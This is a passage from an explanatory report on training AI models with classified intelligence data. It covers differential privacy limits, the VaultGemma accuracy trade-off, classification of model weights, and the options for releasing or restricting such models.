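The formula also limits what a reader can learn about the report from the model. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the reader's odds on a claim about the report by at most *e*^ε. At ε = 1, a probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.67%, and a probability of 50% to at most about 73%.

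Nobody has settled how small ε should be. According to Brännvall and colleagues' summary of NIST's loose guidance, values around 0.1 generally give strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, though values near the top of that range don't always give meaningful protection. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a figure.

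In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google described the standard way to train a neural network under such a limit. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the reports in a batch. The private version changes this as follows:

1. The program calculates a separate gradient *g* for each report.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖). If *C* is 1 and a strange report produces a gradient of length 5, the program shrinks it to a fifth. No report can pull the weights further than any other report at the limit.
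3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is proportional to *C*, so it can mask the contribution of any one report.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
5. It keeps a running account of ε, because every step reveals a little more.

Both changes make the model worse, because clipping reduces what it learns from unusual reports and noise makes the rest of what it learns less precise. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, since the program adds it once per batch regardless of the number of reports, but they need more computing.

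Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy at a large scale. Google trained the 1-billion-weight model from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in 9 billion. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of training passages, it didn't reproduce any of the passages. But it answered only about 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge quiz correctly, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answered 40%. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores 25%, VaultGemma scored 26% and Gemma 3 scored 38%. Google compared VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

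An adapter should lose less performance, because the base model has already learned language from public text, with no noise added during training. The loss can still be large, as it was in Li and colleagues' test.

The guarantee also depends on correct code. Testers can check it with canaries, which give a lower limit on the real ε. If that limit is above the promised value, there is a mistake somewhere, but a limit below it doesn't prove that there is none.

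### When one fact appears in fifty reports

Every differential privacy guarantee has a unit, the thing whose presence it hides. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A field report has about 750 tokens, so it would usually fit in one sequence. But an intelligence agency wants to protect facts more than reports, and important facts recur. A productive informant may appear in 50 reports under the same cover name.

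Removing her from the data means removing all 50, and each removal can multiply the odds by *e*^ε again. The limits add up, so ε = 2 per report becomes 2 × 50 = 100. This is the most that a reader's suspicion could rise under the guarantee, starting from 1% and leaving δ aside:

| Reports that contain the fact | Total ε | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
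| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 50 | 100 | Indistinguishable from certainty |

At 50 reports, the guarantee allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 10⁴³, so it offers no meaningful protection. The other parameter, the failure probability, becomes meaningless even sooner, because with VaultGemma's settings the standard formula allows it to exceed 100% after about a dozen reports.

These are upper limits. Real leakage may be far lower, and the model won't necessarily reveal the fact. But the agency would again have to rely on tests, even though it had accepted a weaker model to get the guarantee.

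Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common. Google acknowledged that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Health researchers want this, because a pattern shared by thousands of patients is medical knowledge. In an intelligence archive, however, the pattern can be the secret. Fifty reports that mention the same harbour may show which harbour the agency is watching.

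The agency could apply the privacy guarantee to each informant instead of each report. To keep the informant's total ε at 2, it would need an ε of 0.04 per report, which takes far more noise. Or it could use only a few reports about each person. Both methods require knowing which reports concern her, which is fairly easy if she has one cover name but much harder if some reports call her "a clerk at the ministry". If the secret is a fact, such as the agency's interest in a harbour, there may be no reliable way to count the reports that concern it.

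Replacing names and removing sensitive subjects before training therefore looks more useful here than a low ε. Differential privacy still makes sense as a second layer for details the editors miss, because most of those will occur only once or twice.

### Which classification the weights should have

An airlock for personal data must establish that nobody can identify a person from what leaves it. A classified model must also satisfy secrecy rules, which were written for documents.

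Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set the basic US rules for classified information. It doesn't mention model weights, but it requires people to carry markings over when they create new material by "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" classified information. A model that can reproduce a secret report fits that description well. It is less clear how to treat a model that has only learned to write like the agency's analysts, or one that holds a few bits of information about each report but can't reproduce any of them.

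The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something secret. Models are good at combining scattered details, so even a model trained only on unclassified reports might need to be classified. The Pentagon plans to try its method on unclassified material first, which avoids most of the risk but perhaps not all of it.

If the agency follows the cautious rule and gives the weights the highest label in the training data, lowering that label later will be difficult. Under the order, information can be declassified mainly by the official who classified it, that person's successor or superior, or someone they have formally appointed. Two million reports may come from dozens of offices and several allied countries. Each office or country would have to judge whether the weights still contain its secrets. Nobody can find out by reading the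 weights, so they would have to rely on tests that can miss 150 leaking reports.

Waiting for declassification won't help either, because the model will be obsolete long before then. Many US secrets lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but the order lets agencies protect the identities of human sources for more than 50.

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it. If Los Alamos trained a model on its records of nuclear tests, the model might generate weapons information that the records didn't contain, and the law would presumably cover that too.

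An agency can reduce the uncertainty by deciding classification levels before training begins. US agencies already write classification guides, which list what is classified in a programme and at what level. A guide for a training project could state the level of the weights, checkpoints and test results, and name the person who may change it.

### The alternatives to release

The agency doesn't have to choose between releasing the weights and wasting the model.

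| Option | What other people receive | Can the agency stop later? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | The whole model | No | Any missed secret is out for good |
| Offer a query service | Answers | Yes, but they keep past answers | Every answer may contain a secret |
| Keep the model at the level of its data | Nothing outside that level | Yes | Fewer people can use it |

DARE UK suggests that an outside party test a query service's limits on questions. This is good advice because people get around such limits. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that campaigns to copy its models' abilities had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Creating false accounts would be much harder in an agency that gives every user a hardware key, but several colleagues could still pool the answers they receive. Returning only a single label per answer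 reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

For personal data, a well-guarded query service is often a good compromise. It works less well for classified data if the users' clearance is lower than the model's classification. Each answer then moves from a more secret network to a less secret one, and a cross-domain solution won't detect a secret that the model has paraphrased. A person would have to read every answer, which removes most of the benefit of having the model.

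Keeping the model at the classification of its data avoids these problems. The agency can also move it to another network if everyone there is already allowed to read all the reports and has no outside knowledge or tools that the original users lacked. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a model computed from personal data can't contain more information about the people in the data than the data do, and the same reasoning applies to intelligence reports. When intelligence is compartmented, few groups of users will be allowed to read all the reports, which is another reason to train only on reports that every user may read.

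The company that supplied the base model may want the adapter, to learn from it or to improve its next product. The agency should refuse. The company still has its own model, and the agency can send it a short table of error rates and some invented reports on which the adapter did badly. A cleared reviewer can read these in full before they leave, which isn't possible with 4 billion weights.
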